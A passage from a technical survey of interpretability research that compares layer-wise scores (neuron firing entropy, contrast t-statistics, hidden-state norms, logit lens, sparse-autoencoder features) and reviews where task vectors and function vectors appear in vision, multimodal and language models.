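Hojel and colleagues conclude that task vectors in vision are distributed throughout the encoder and decoder, unlike those in language models. Their main evidence is a segmentation test that compared running the REINFORCE search on the encoder alone, the decoder alone, and both together. Averaged over the four groups of test images, the encoder alone scored 0.125, the decoder alone 0.31, and both together 0.325. (The combined score is lower than the 0.353 in the main result.) Searching both parts beat searching the decoder alone in three groups and tied with it in the fourth.

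Adding the encoder helps very little. Hojel and colleagues call it crucial to intervene in both parts, which is hard to reconcile with the decoder getting 95% of the combined result by itself. The greedy search supports their claim better, because there the decoder alone reached only 0.26, while both parts together reached 0.32. The greedy search also reached 0.19 in the encoder with fewer layers to choose from, so 0.125 cannot be the best result possible there.

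The decoder has another advantage that may have little to do with depth. Interventions there can act directly on the tokens of the output quarter, from which the model produces its answer, while encoder interventions can affect those tokens only through the query and the extra token. Repeating the decoder search without the output quarter could separate the effect of layers from that of tokens.

Even clear success in both the encoder and the decoder would only show where a task can be inserted, which may differ from where the model infers it. With a normal prompt, the decoder can still use the example's tokens, so the model might infer some of the task in the decoder and some earlier. The replacements bypass that process because the example is no longer in the prompt. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that, on segmentation, averages inserted in the decoder are nearly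 enough to replace the example, and averages inserted in the encoder add a little.

### Later image and multimodal models

Hu and Sucholutsky (2026), in *What You Show Is Not What You Get*, studied SegGPT, a later model that specialises in segmentation. They used probes instead of the variance ratio, mostly on the last of its 24 layers. SegGPT sometimes marks too much, such as a whole person when the example marks only a face. In 1,085 such cases, probes on the last layer could still separate the requested part from the rest of the object, with an average score of 0.926, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

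A face and a body look different, so this alone doesn't show that the network represents which one was requested. Hu and Sucholutsky kept the pictures the same and changed only which part the example marked. A probe gave a region a higher probability of being the target when the example requested it. The average increase was 0.30 in cases where the model marked too much. Information about the task was therefore still readable at the end of the network, even though the output only partly reflected it. This means a profile for SegGPT could be high in the last layer even on prompts that the model gets wrong.

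*Where and What Matters* (Ma, Gou and colleagues, 2025) studies models that read images and text together. It reports that earlier search methods that sample positions at random, as REINFORCE does, selected different positions on repeated runs, and that some of these positions had little or no effect on the model's predictions. If the same holds for MAE-VQGAN, one search finds only one of several sets of positions that work, and a map of that set would be weak evidence of where the task information has to be.

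Ma and colleagues instead chose heads by how much their output changes when examples are added to the prompt. The pattern of changes was stable across samples for the same model and task, but differed between models and between tasks. On questions about photographs taken by blind people, inserting vectors at the highest-ranked heads gave 58.3% accuracy with Qwen-VL-7B, against 45.6% for the best earlier method. Finding the positions took 88 seconds, compared with 6,000 for the earlier method. Accuracy fell sharply when they used more than 300 heads. These results are compatible with the failure of the top scores in MAE-VQGAN, because Ma and colleagues used a different score and also chose which vector to insert at each head by trial and error.

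A method can also use every layer without ranking them. *TaskVICL* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chooses examples for a prompt by comparing hidden states at the last input token, with equal weight for all layers. Only 12% of the selected examples were the same when the question about a photograph concerned its main object as when it concerned the setting. With Qwen3-VL, average accuracy was 81.4%, against 76.7% for a method that learns a weight for each layer, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

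Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, come closest to contradicting the claim that visual tasks are spread out. They gave OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL examples of a relation such as "above" or "holding", then asked for the object in that relation to another. They measured each head's effect separately and found that a few heads, mostly in intermediate layers, had a large effect. Adding up the average outputs of about ten of these heads gave a vector that improved accuracy without examples, but including many more heads lowered accuracy. They inserted the vector at layer 19 for artificial scenes and at layer 8 for real photographs.

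However, the two studies examined different token positions. Fu and colleagues followed earlier work on language models and examined only the last token in the language part of the model, where it is about to name the answer. Hojel and colleagues' model had no such token, so they searched across the image. Their model also had to produce a whole picture, and it may need instructions at many positions for that even if it infers the task in only a few heads. Telling whether vision itself makes the difference would require searching all the token positions in a model like Qwen3-VL in the same way.

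## What other token scores are used, and what does each one measure?

The variance ratio is one of several ways to turn the activations at a token position into a number. Researchers also count how often a neuron fires, compare its activity under two conditions, measure the length of the hidden state, convert the hidden state into a word, or break it down into learned features. Two of these scores can peak at opposite ends of the same network because they measure different things.

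### How often a neuron fires

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for neurons that respond to particular languages, though the same arithmetic works for tasks. They gave several models Wikipedia text in up to seven languages, with 100 million tokens of each, and counted a neuron as active at a token if its activation was above zero. If $p_k$ is the share of tokens in language $k$ on which the neuron was active, its language activation probability entropy is

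$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k, \qquad p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Dividing each firing rate by their sum gives shares that add up to 1. The entropy of these shares is low when one language has most of the total and highest when all languages have equal shares, so a low score means the neuron is specialised.

If a neuron fires on 80% of French tokens, 10% of English tokens and 10% of Chinese tokens, its shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and its entropy is 0.64. A neuron that fires on 80% of tokens in all three languages has the maximum entropy, 1.10. But a neuron that fires on 0.8% of French tokens, 0.1% of English tokens and 0.1% of Chinese tokens also has an entropy of 0.64, although it rarely fires. Tang and colleagues therefore also set a minimum firing rate. In LLaMA-2 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, a neuron had to fire on more than 51.5% of tokens in at least one language.

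Tang and colleagues selected about 1% of each model's neurons and counted how many were in each layer. In LLaMA-2 70B, the second layer had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four layers had more than 1,000 each. They suggest that the first layers convert text from different languages into a shared form and the last layers convert it back into words of one language. In support of this, they found that the hidden states for translations of the same text became more alike over the early layers and less alike towards the end.

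They describe the curve as a skewed U, but their counts also have a smaller hump. The total across languages rises to about 760 at layer 60, then falls to about 360 around layer 70 before the final climb.

The early peak is also missing in BLOOM 7B, another of their models, which has 30 layers and was trained on a more even mix of languages. Its first 20 layers contain about 1% of its language-specific neurons, and its last three contain more than 70%. The conclusion that these neurons are mostly in the first and last layers fits LLaMA-2 much better than BLOOM.

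The method selects a fixed share of all neurons, so if neurons in one layer become more specialised, they can displace selected neurons in another layer that hasn't changed. The curve shows how the most specialised 1% of neurons are distributed across layers, but doesn't measure how much each layer has to do with language.

The score also doesn't measure how strongly a neuron fires. Tang and colleagues tried using the average activation instead of the firing rate, but switching off the neurons they found for one language then harmed other languages more.

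To test what the selected neurons respond to, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, rewrote Hindi sentences in the Latin alphabet, kept the words and their order, and repeated the selection. In Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model, the neurons selected for the two versions were almost entirely different. For languages that don't normally use the Latin alphabet, the overlap between versions (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) was typically below 0.3. Romanised text also shared almost no neurons with English.

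Shuffling the words within each sentence mattered much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai, the overlap often stayed above 0.7. A peak in this profile may therefore show where the network processes characters and familiar words, and is weak evidence about grammar or meaning. That would also explain the peaks near the input and output, the layers closest to the actual tokens.

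### Contrast between two kinds of input

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison in language models, using 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, each 12 words long. They recorded the hidden state at the last token after every layer and treated each entry as a unit, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per hidden state has 131,072 units.

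Each unit's score is the t-statistic from Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_S - \bar{x}_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/n_S + s_N^2/n_N}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the unit's average activation, $s^2$ is its variance and $n$ is the number of inputs, for sentences ($S$) and made-up words ($N$). A large positive score means the unit is reliably more active for sentences than for made-up words.

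The score $t$ depends on the number of inputs as well as the size of the difference. If a unit averages 2.0 on sentences and 1.5 on made-up words, with a variance of 1 in both, then $t$ is 5.5 with 240 inputs of each kind but only 1.1 with ten. This difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance with 240 inputs of each kind, but unremarkable with ten. The unit's variance-ratio score is between 1.06 and 1.07 in both cases.

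AlKhamissi and colleagues drew layer profiles in two ways. One shows what percentage of each layer's units are among the 1% with the highest scores in the whole network. The other uses each unit's p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference between the two kinds of input at least as large as the one observed if both had the same effect on the unit. For each layer, they added up $1-p$ for the units whose $p$ was below 0.05 after a correction for testing many units, then divided by the number of units in the layer.

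Every unit that passes the test adds between 0.95 and 1, so this second index is almost the same as the share of units that pass. A unit with a $t$ of 6 counts about as much as one with a $t$ of 60. With enough inputs, even tiny differences pass the test, and the curve could become high and flat across the network.

Researchers applied the same method to two other abilities. They compared hard sums with easy ones to test demanding reasoning, and stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs or maps to test reasoning about other people's beliefs. The highest-scoring units for language and for hard sums were clustered in certain layers, while those for beliefs were spread more widely.

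The wide spread may be noise. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that it might be due to having only ten stories of each kind. With so few inputs, chance strongly affects which units score highest, and those units can be in any layer.

A simple check is to split the inputs in half, select units from each half separately, and compare the two selections. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues did this for 67 points of English grammar in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), with 500 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences in each half. The two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the grammar point. When they labelled correct sentences at random, the overlap was about 1%.

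Even a stable peak can reflect any difference between the two sets of inputs. The hard sums used numbers from 100 to 200 and the easy ones numbers up to 20, so a unit that responds to three-digit numbers would score highly whether or not it helps with arithmetic. Sentences also differ from made-up words in vocabulary and grammar, so AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the language units on scrambled real words and on grammatical sentences built around made-up words. The units responded most strongly to ordinary sentences, as the brain's language areas do. This result is an average over all the selected units, though, so it doesn't show what the units in any one layer respond to.

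AlKhamissi and colleagues tested separately, by ablation, whether the models need these units. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) did the same in 16 models, five of which also process images.

### The length of a hidden state

A score can also do without labels. The length of a hidden state, or its L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Another score measures how far a layer moves the hidden state:

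$$S_i^{(l)} = \lVert h_i^{(l)} \rVert_2, \qquad D_i^{(l)} = \lVert h_i^{(l)} - h_i^{(l-1)} \rVert_2 = \lVert a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)} \rVert_2$$

The last step follows from the update formula, in which the attention part adds $a$ and the feed-forward part adds $m$. Averaging either score over all tokens gives a layer profile, although a few tokens with extremely large activations can dominate the average.

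The two scores can give different profiles because a layer can move a hidden state without changing its length. If a layer turns the hidden state (3, 0) into (0, 3), the length stays at 3 but the hidden state has moved by about 4.2. A profile of lengths would be flat at this layer, even though the layer rotated the hidden state by 90 degrees.

The hidden state's length can also grow with depth whatever the task, because each layer adds to a running sum. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at a right angle to all the earlier ones, the sum would have length 2 after four layers and length 4 after 16. The movement would be 1 at every layer, but it would seem to shrink with depth if researchers divided it by the length of the hidden state.

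Ghosh, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation*, scored each token in 732 sentences by the length of its activation vector in BERT. They used only layer 8 of 12, because earlier research suggested that BERT moves from sentence structure to meaning in its middle layers. They conclude that layer 8 gives the most weight to meaningful words and is important for combining structure with meaning.

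Their scores give this limited support. In "Who is the prime minister of Canada?", the highest lengths were 21.98 for "prime", 21.41 for "minister" and 21.40 for "Canada", but "of" was close behind at 21.38. In "Who is the president of France?", the question mark had the second-highest length. A separate table for the first sentence also gives different values at the same layer, with the question mark's length at 10.9 in one table and 19.8 in the other.

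Results from one layer chosen in advance cannot show that anything is concentrated there, because concentration means that the layer has more of something than the others. The results at layer 8 would look the same if meaningful words had the longest hidden states in all 12 layers. Ghosh and colleagues compared layer 8 with layer 9 for only one sentence. Nine of its ten tokens had shorter hidden states at layer 9, but the largest drop was for "of", which does little to suggest that layer 8 favours meaningful words.

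BERT's design makes such comparisons even harder to interpret. At the end of each layer, BERT rescales every hidden state so that its 768 entries have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which gives all hidden states the same length, $\sqrt{768}$ or about 27.7. BERT then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. Lengths differ between tokens in a layer only because this step affects their entries differently. Hidden states could be shorter at layer 9 just because the learned weights in this step are smaller there.

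Movement is a better indicator than length of where a network computes something, because it measures what a layer adds. But every input moves the hidden state, so a peak in movement doesn't link the layer to a particular task. Comparing the hidden states for two inputs can make that link. Ghosh and colleagues compared "Enjoying a beautiful day at the park!" with a version that replaced "day" with "walk" and "park" with "beach". The hidden states differed by 17.8 and 15.8 at the two changed words, and by 8.9 even at the unchanged word "at". Measuring these distances at every layer would show where a change in the task has the largest effect, but it would require matched pairs of inputs, as the t-statistic does.

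### The logit lens

Merullo and colleagues found the point at which "Warsaw" replaced "Poland" by applying the model's output step after every layer. This method is known as the logit lens, and a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, at each layer:

$$z^{(l)} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{(l)})$$

Here $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the rescaling that the model normally applies after its last layer, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits. The rank of a word is 1 plus the number of tokens with higher logits, so rank 1 is the top prediction. Researchers can also convert the logits into probabilities and track the answer's probability.

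To get a layer profile, researchers combine the ranks or probabilities over many prompts. The average rank can be misleading, because if the answer has rank 1 in nine prompts and rank 10,001 in the tenth, the average is 1,001. The median rank, or the share of prompts where the answer ranks first, gives a more useful curve.

*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project, measures the layer at which a word's rank settles. Rathi tracked the rank of the word that actually came next in the text, and counted it as settled once it did not change for five layers in a row. The data were 2,500 sentences of news, science, stories, social media posts and computer code, and the main model was Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers. Conjunctions such as "and" settled at layer 21.9 on average, determiners such as "the" at about layer 25, and names at layer 27.9.

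Much of this difference probably comes from Rathi's rule of assigning words that never settle to the last layer. If the settling layer is the first of the five, a rank can settle no later than layer 24, so an average of 27.9 would mean that at least 96% of the names never settled. The same rule would explain many of the other late averages, since any average above 24 has to include words that never settled.

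A rank in the thousands is also less likely than a rank of 1 to stay exactly the same. Rathi found that the correct verb did not rank first at any layer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 32.6% for determiners. The late averages may therefore show that verbs and names are hard to predict, rather than that the model processes them in its last layers.

The logit lens is least reliable in the early layers, where the hidden states may not yet be in a form that the output step can use. For this reason, Rathi excluded words that settled before layer 10 from the averages. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for this by training a small conversion for each layer, but the extra training makes the method more like a probe.

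For a task such as naming capitals, the logit lens measures how readable the answer is at each layer. A high rank for "Warsaw" means that the answer can be read at that layer in the model's output vocabulary. A much earlier layer may already encode that the prompt is about capitals, but in a form that doesn't resemble any single word.

### Counting learned features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes counts of neurons hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few vectors from a long learned list:

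$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Here $h$ is the original vector and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and $\mathrm{ReLU}$ replaces negative values with 0. Training sets the $W$ and $b$ terms to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping most features at 0. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for a single concept. They usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so a layer profile can count the features in each layer that meet some criterion.

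Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, combined this method with the entropy score from Tang and colleagues. They looked for features that fired in nearly every example of one language and less than half as often in any other. In Llama 3.2 1B, only 540 of about two million features qualified, most of them in the middle to late layers. Features shared by at least nine of the 15 languages were mainly in the early to middle layers.

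This profile lacks the early peak seen in LLaMA-2 70B. Measuring features rather than neurons probably doesn't explain the difference, because Andrylie and colleagues found a similar distribution for the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.2 1B.

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Insight to Action*, counted features for three tasks in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers: mathematics, summarising conversations, and translating English into Chinese. They first looked for features that fired on a large share of examples, such as 80%, at one chosen token. They then doubled each feature's contribution to the hidden state and measured how the model's score on the task changed. The number of features that pass both steps in layer $l$ is

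$$N_l = \#\{f \text{ in layer } l : q_f \geq 0.8 \text{ and } \Delta_f > 0\}$$

where $q_f$ is the share of examples on which feature $f$ fires and $\Delta_f$ is the average change in the score. The mathematics features were dispersed across all layers, while the summarisation and translation features were concentrated in the middle to late layers. Shi and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning involves the full depth of the model.

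A repeated test gives some support to the spread across layers. Searches for mathematics features with three different sets of problems all placed the same three features, in layers 10, 14 and 24, among the top five. This makes it unlikely that the spread is entirely due to chance or to one set of problems.

These features may not be specific to one task, because the method checks whether a feature fires often and helps with a task, but not whether it does the same for other tasks. Feature 892 in layer 11, which helped most with translation, was also among the top five for mathematics on one set of problems. Some of the features may help with following instructions or writing fluent answers in general.

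Shi and colleagues also chose the token separately for each task, so the profiles may differ partly because they come from different kinds of token. They may have counted the same information more than once, since they analysed hidden states. A hidden state is a running sum of what the layers have added so far, so the autoencoders at several layers may each have a feature for the same information. Andrylie and colleagues avoided this problem by using the outputs of the feed-forward parts, which contain only what each layer adds.

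Doubling a feature provides evidence the other scores don't, because it changes the network and measures the result. It shows that more of the feature can help, but the model may not depend on the feature at its normal strength.

### Same layers, different neurons

A total for each layer doesn't identify the neurons or features it includes. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) show how much information this can omit. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code, reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about people. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the largest effect on the answer, as estimated by attribution patching (a quick approximation of activation patching) rather than by an activation score.

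The selected neurons were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers for all four kinds of task, although language tasks also had many in the early layers. But the neurons selected for two tasks of different kinds overlapped by only 3.0% on average, compared with 12.9% for two tasks of the same kind. Two tasks can therefore have nearly identical layer profiles but use almost entirely different neurons.

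The table lists what each of the five kinds of score requires and what a peak in that score can suggest about a layer. None of the scores shows where the weights responsible for a task are stored.

| Score | Labels needed | Cost | What a peak can suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | The language or task of each text | One pass over a large amount of text | The language or task is readable |
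| Contrast (t-statistic) | Two matched sets of inputs | One pass over a few hundred short inputs | The difference between the sets is readable |
| Length or movement of the hidden state | None | One pass | For movement, that the layer computes something; for length alone, very little |
| Logit lens | The expected answer | One pass, plus the output step at every layer | The answer is readable; a sharp rise may show where the network computes it |
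| Sparse-autoencoder features | Examples of the task, or texts sorted by language | Training an autoencoder for every layer, unless public ones exist, and extra runs to amplify features | The task or language is readable; amplification can show that the network is able to use a feature |

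## Where does the task appear when a language model learns it from examples?

A language model predicts the next word from the last token of its prompt, so researchers who study in-context learning usually measure that one position at every layer. They don't need the search over image patches that MAE-VQGAN required. The first two such studies, both from 2023, changed activations and found the strongest effects on the output in early-middle or middle layers. Later work mostly agrees that the task is easiest to find near the middle. It is less clear how early the task appears, and whether it disappears towards the output or only changes form.

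### Moving one hidden state

Hendel and colleagues proposed that a model handles a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" in two steps. Up to some layer $L$, it encodes the rule as a vector at the last arrow, and in later layers it applies the rule to "Corn". This is hard to test in a normal run because every layer can attend to both the examples and the query, so the two steps could overlap.

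To separate them, they ran the model on the examples with an unrelated query, "Plum", and saved the hidden state at the last arrow after layer $L$. This state could hold the rule but nothing about "Corn". They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the hidden state at the arrow with the saved one, again after layer $L$. The second prompt contained no examples, so if the model performed the task, the saved state had supplied the rule.

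Trying every $L$ gives a causal layer profile. Hendel and colleagues did this with seven models and 18 tasks, including translation, plurals, capitals and simple operations on letters. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer. At the best layer, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt, while they reached 10–20% with the query alone.

The hidden state may still contain the rule after the profile falls from its peak. A state from a late layer has few layers left to apply the rule, and it probably already contains the answer for "Plum". The profile is high only where the rule is present and later layers can still use it.

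The peak came at a similar layer number in three sizes of LLaMA, even though the networks have 32, 40 and 60 layers. Layer 15, for example, would be at a normalised depth of 0.47 in the smallest and 0.25 in the largest. Normalised depth can therefore make two profiles look different when their peaks are the same number of layers from the input. Schilling and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where a given degree of separation appeared at the same layer number in shallow and deep networks.

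In a further test, the examples stayed in the prompt but the inserted vector came from another task. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector came from the "-ing" task, the model gave the "-ing" form in 95% of cases. For two other pairs of tasks, its output matched the vector's task in 77% and 78% of cases. So the later layers relied mainly on the state at the arrow, although they could still attend to the examples. All of these tasks had single-token answers, and a longer answer might need more than one such vector.

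### Which heads deliver it

If the rule is in the hidden state at the last token, some attention heads must have brought it there from the examples. Todd and colleagues ranked the heads by their average indirect effect. They recorded a head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task and averaged it. Then they gave the model a prompt with shuffled answers, such as "France → Tokyo, Japan → Paris, Poland →", which no longer shows a consistent rule. In that run they replaced the output of this one head with its average, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer $y$:

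$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde p\big)$$

Here $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$, $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is its average over proper prompts for task $t$, and $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt. To get the head's average indirect effect, they averaged this quantity over the shuffled prompts for each task, then averaged the results over all tasks.

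If a head raises the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.10 to 0.16, its effect on that prompt is 0.06. If it has the same effect on half of the tasks and none on the rest, its average indirect effect is 0.03. The average therefore tends to be higher for heads that help with many tasks, and a head that is vital for one task out of 40 would rank low.

Of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, the ten with the highest average indirect effect are mostly in the early-middle layers. At the last token, they attend mainly to the answers in the examples. Todd and colleagues added up these heads' average outputs for a task and called the sum a function vector. Adding it to the last token's hidden state at layer 9 of 28 raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in prompts without examples. In the 80-layer Llama 2 70B, adding a function vector at layer 26 raised the same average from 8.2% to 83.8%. These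 figures cover only queries that the model could answer with ten examples in the prompt.

Todd and colleagues also tried adding the vector at other layers. It worked well in the early-middle layers, but its effect dropped sharply in the late ones. They conclude that the vector triggers computations in later layers rather than directly containing the answer, because an answer should work as well when added late as when added early. The study thus contains two causal profiles. The profile of head effects shows where task information reaches the last token, and the profile of insertions shows how late that information can arrive and still be useful.

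### Two kinds of head at slightly different depths

Before function vectors, the leading explanation of in-context learning was the induction head. When an induction head reaches a token that appeared earlier in the text, it attends to the token that followed it then, which helps the model repeat that token. If "Paris" followed "France" earlier in the prompt, the head can help produce "Paris" when "France" appears again, but copying alone cannot produce "Warsaw" if the prompt doesn't contain it.

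Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To score induction, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured how strongly each head, at each token in the second copy, attended to the token that had followed it in the first. This score is observational, since it records what the network does without changing anything. They scored function-vector heads by their average indirect effect, which is a causal measure.

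They then took the top 2% of heads on each score, about 20 of the 1,024 heads in a model such as Pythia 6.9B. The induction heads were generally in early-middle layers and the function-vector heads slightly deeper. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups. Function-vector heads still typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, so the two scores were related.

This relationship had made earlier ablation studies misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads, accuracy on tasks with ten examples fell more than when they ablated random heads. But when they spared the induction heads that were also among the top function-vector heads, accuracy fell about as much as it did with random heads, at least in models with more than a billion weights. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy sharply. In the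 smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

Some earlier studies measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure the result was reversed, and induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million weights, although the gap narrowed in larger models. The depth at which a model "learns in context" therefore depends on whether the phrase means performing a task from examples or making use of a long text.

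Yin and Steinhardt suggest that function-vector heads may be deeper because they compute something more abstract, but they describe this as speculation. They also found that many function-vector heads have high induction scores early in training, which later fall, and that no heads changed in the opposite direction. A profile of induction heads partway through training would therefore include some that later become function-vector heads.

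### Colon, headquarters, Rome

Both 2023 studies show that task information in the middle of a network can steer the output. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) looked at how the last token's representation changes from layer to layer without intervening. They gave Idefics2, a 32-layer model that reads text and images, five examples of a task such as naming capitals. The inputs were words in some prompts, as in "Greece : Athens", and pictures in others. They applied the logit lens to the last colon, after which the model has to answer.

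When the task was to name a capital, the early layers usually decoded to "auf", which in this model stands for the colon itself. The middle layers decoded to words such as "headquarters", and the last layers to a city such as "Rome". Luo and colleagues divide the network into an input phase (roughly the first 50% of layers), a task phase (the next 40%), and an answer phase (the last 10%). The proportions were about the same for text and pictures.

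These phases are observational, and their boundaries depend on the method. Luo and colleagues chose one word for the input, one for the task and one for the answer, and compared their probabilities. One word can be the most probable of the three at a layer even if all three are improbable. Before the halfway point, the hidden state could also represent the task in a form that doesn't resemble "headquarters" or any other word. The start of the task phase is better read as the depth by which the hidden state represents the task as a word, which could be well after it first represents the task.

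Their patching experiments give causal evidence that the middle layers represent the task. They took the last delimiter's hidden state from a run with text examples and inserted it into a run that contained only a picture. Idefics2 then answered correctly 51% of the time on average across six tasks, compared with 18% when it had the text examples in its prompt and 43% when it had picture examples. Hidden states from the task phase worked best. States from Mistral, the language model Idefics2 was built from, worked equally well (52%), so Idefics2 had apparently kept a representation of tasks that it learned before it could process images.

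### Small networks with known tasks

Nobody can list the tasks in a language model's training data or say how certain the model should be about the task after two examples. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) avoided this problem in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* by training small transformers on artificial sequences.

One network received rolls of a biased die, where the task is the set of probabilities for the six faces. A second received input-output pairs that followed a noisy linear rule, where the task is the rule's weights. The third received Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol's probability depends only on the symbol before it, and the task is the table of those probabilities. The networks for dice and chains had 6 layers, and the one for linear rules had 16.

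They define a task vector as the average hidden state late in that task's sequences, minus the average over all tasks. If the network keeps the task separate from everything else, the hidden state at position $t$ should be close to a sum,

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \theta_z + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average hidden state at that position, $\theta_z$ is the vector for task $z$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ is a vector for the current symbol $s_t$.

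Yan and colleagues tested this on three tasks. They grouped the hidden states by task and current symbol, and measured the variance remaining within the groups. They then split the between-group variance into parts due to the task, the symbol, and their interaction, which is whatever the sum of the task and symbol effects doesn't capture. The table shows the results for Markov chains, with layers numbered from 0.

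| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that task and symbol leave unexplained | 3.7% | 7.1% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Interaction, as a share of variance between groups | <0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

The unexplained share is the inverse of a variance-ratio score whose groups are pairs of task and symbol. The score would be about 14 at layer 1 and about 200 at layer 5, so anyone using it would pick layer 5, the last layer. But half of the variance between groups at that layer is interaction, meaning that the task's effect on the hidden state depends on the current symbol, so one fixed vector per task describes that effect poorly.

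The interaction also grew with depth for linear rules, from less than 0.1% at layer 4 to 11.7% at layer 14, but for dice it never exceeded 1.3%. The difference may come from how each prediction is computed. The next roll of a die doesn't depend on the current one, so the prediction depends only on the task. In a Markov chain, the prediction is the row of the table for the current symbol, and for a linear rule it is the product of the weights and the current input. Layers that prepare the last two predictions have to combine the task with the input in a way that a simple sum can't express.

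A second analysis of the Markov network supports this. Yan and colleagues predicted each hidden state from the task label, the current symbol and the network's own output logits. Including the logits accounted for nearly all of the late interaction. They then asked how much the task label adds once the other two are known:

$$\Delta R^2_{task} = \frac{R^2_{all} - R^2_{without\ task}}{1 - R^2_{without\ task}}$$

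Each $R^2$ is the share of variance that a set of predictors explains, so the result is the share of the remaining variance that the task label explains. This share was 0.03–0.05 at layers 0 and 1, about 0.70 at layers 2 and 3, and 0.42 at layer 5. The three predictors together explained 92–97% of the variance at every layer. If they explained 95% at every layer, the task label would add about 12 percentage points at layers 2 and 3, but only about 4 at layer 5.

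The unexplained variance is lowest at the last layer, but the task makes its largest separate contribution at layers 2 and 3, which Yan and colleagues recommend for extracting task vectors. Because the logits depend on the task, including them among the predictors leaves less for the task label to explain. The decline in the task's separate contribution after layer 3 therefore doesn't show that the network has lost the task.

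### Steering and removing the task

The decomposition is observational, but Yan and colleagues also intervened in the small networks. At a chosen layer, they took the part of the hidden state that lies in the task subspace (all combinations of the three task vectors) and replaced it with a random mixture, such as 50% of one task, 30% of another and 20% of the third. If the task vectors control the prediction, the output should match the three ideal predictions mixed in the same proportions.

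For Markov chains, the gap between the two (measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions) fell from 0.23 to 0.06. For dice it fell from 0.11 to 0.03, and for linear rules the prediction error fell from 2.8 to 1.1. Swapping two of the task vectors in the Markov network leaves the subspace unchanged, but the gap was still 0.14 after the swap, so the individual vectors matter as well as the subspace.

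In another experiment, Yan and colleagues trained the networks on three common tasks and many rare ones, and also tested them on tasks outside the training data. When they removed the task subspace of the common tasks from the middle layers, the Markov network lost 132% of the benefit it normally gets from context on a common task, so it predicted worse than it would have without context. On new tasks, it lost only 13% of the benefit.

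They also used optimisation on data from the rare tasks to find a different set of directions, nearly at right angles to the task subspace. Removing these directions caused a loss of 99.6% on new tasks and 2.1% on common ones. The other two networks gave similar results. The separation held in the middle layers and broke down only in the last layers.

This limits what a profile of task vectors can show. If the vectors come from tasks that a model already performs well, the profile may be flat at a layer where the model is learning an unfamiliar task in other directions.

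Some tasks may have no compact task vector. Yan and colleagues also trained a network on random symbols with a string of balanced brackets scattered among them, where the task is the string. At positions where a bracket had to match one much further back, the whole string and the last three brackets together explained almost none of the variance in the hidden states. The hidden states tracked the full sequence of brackets so far.

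### Twelve pretrained models

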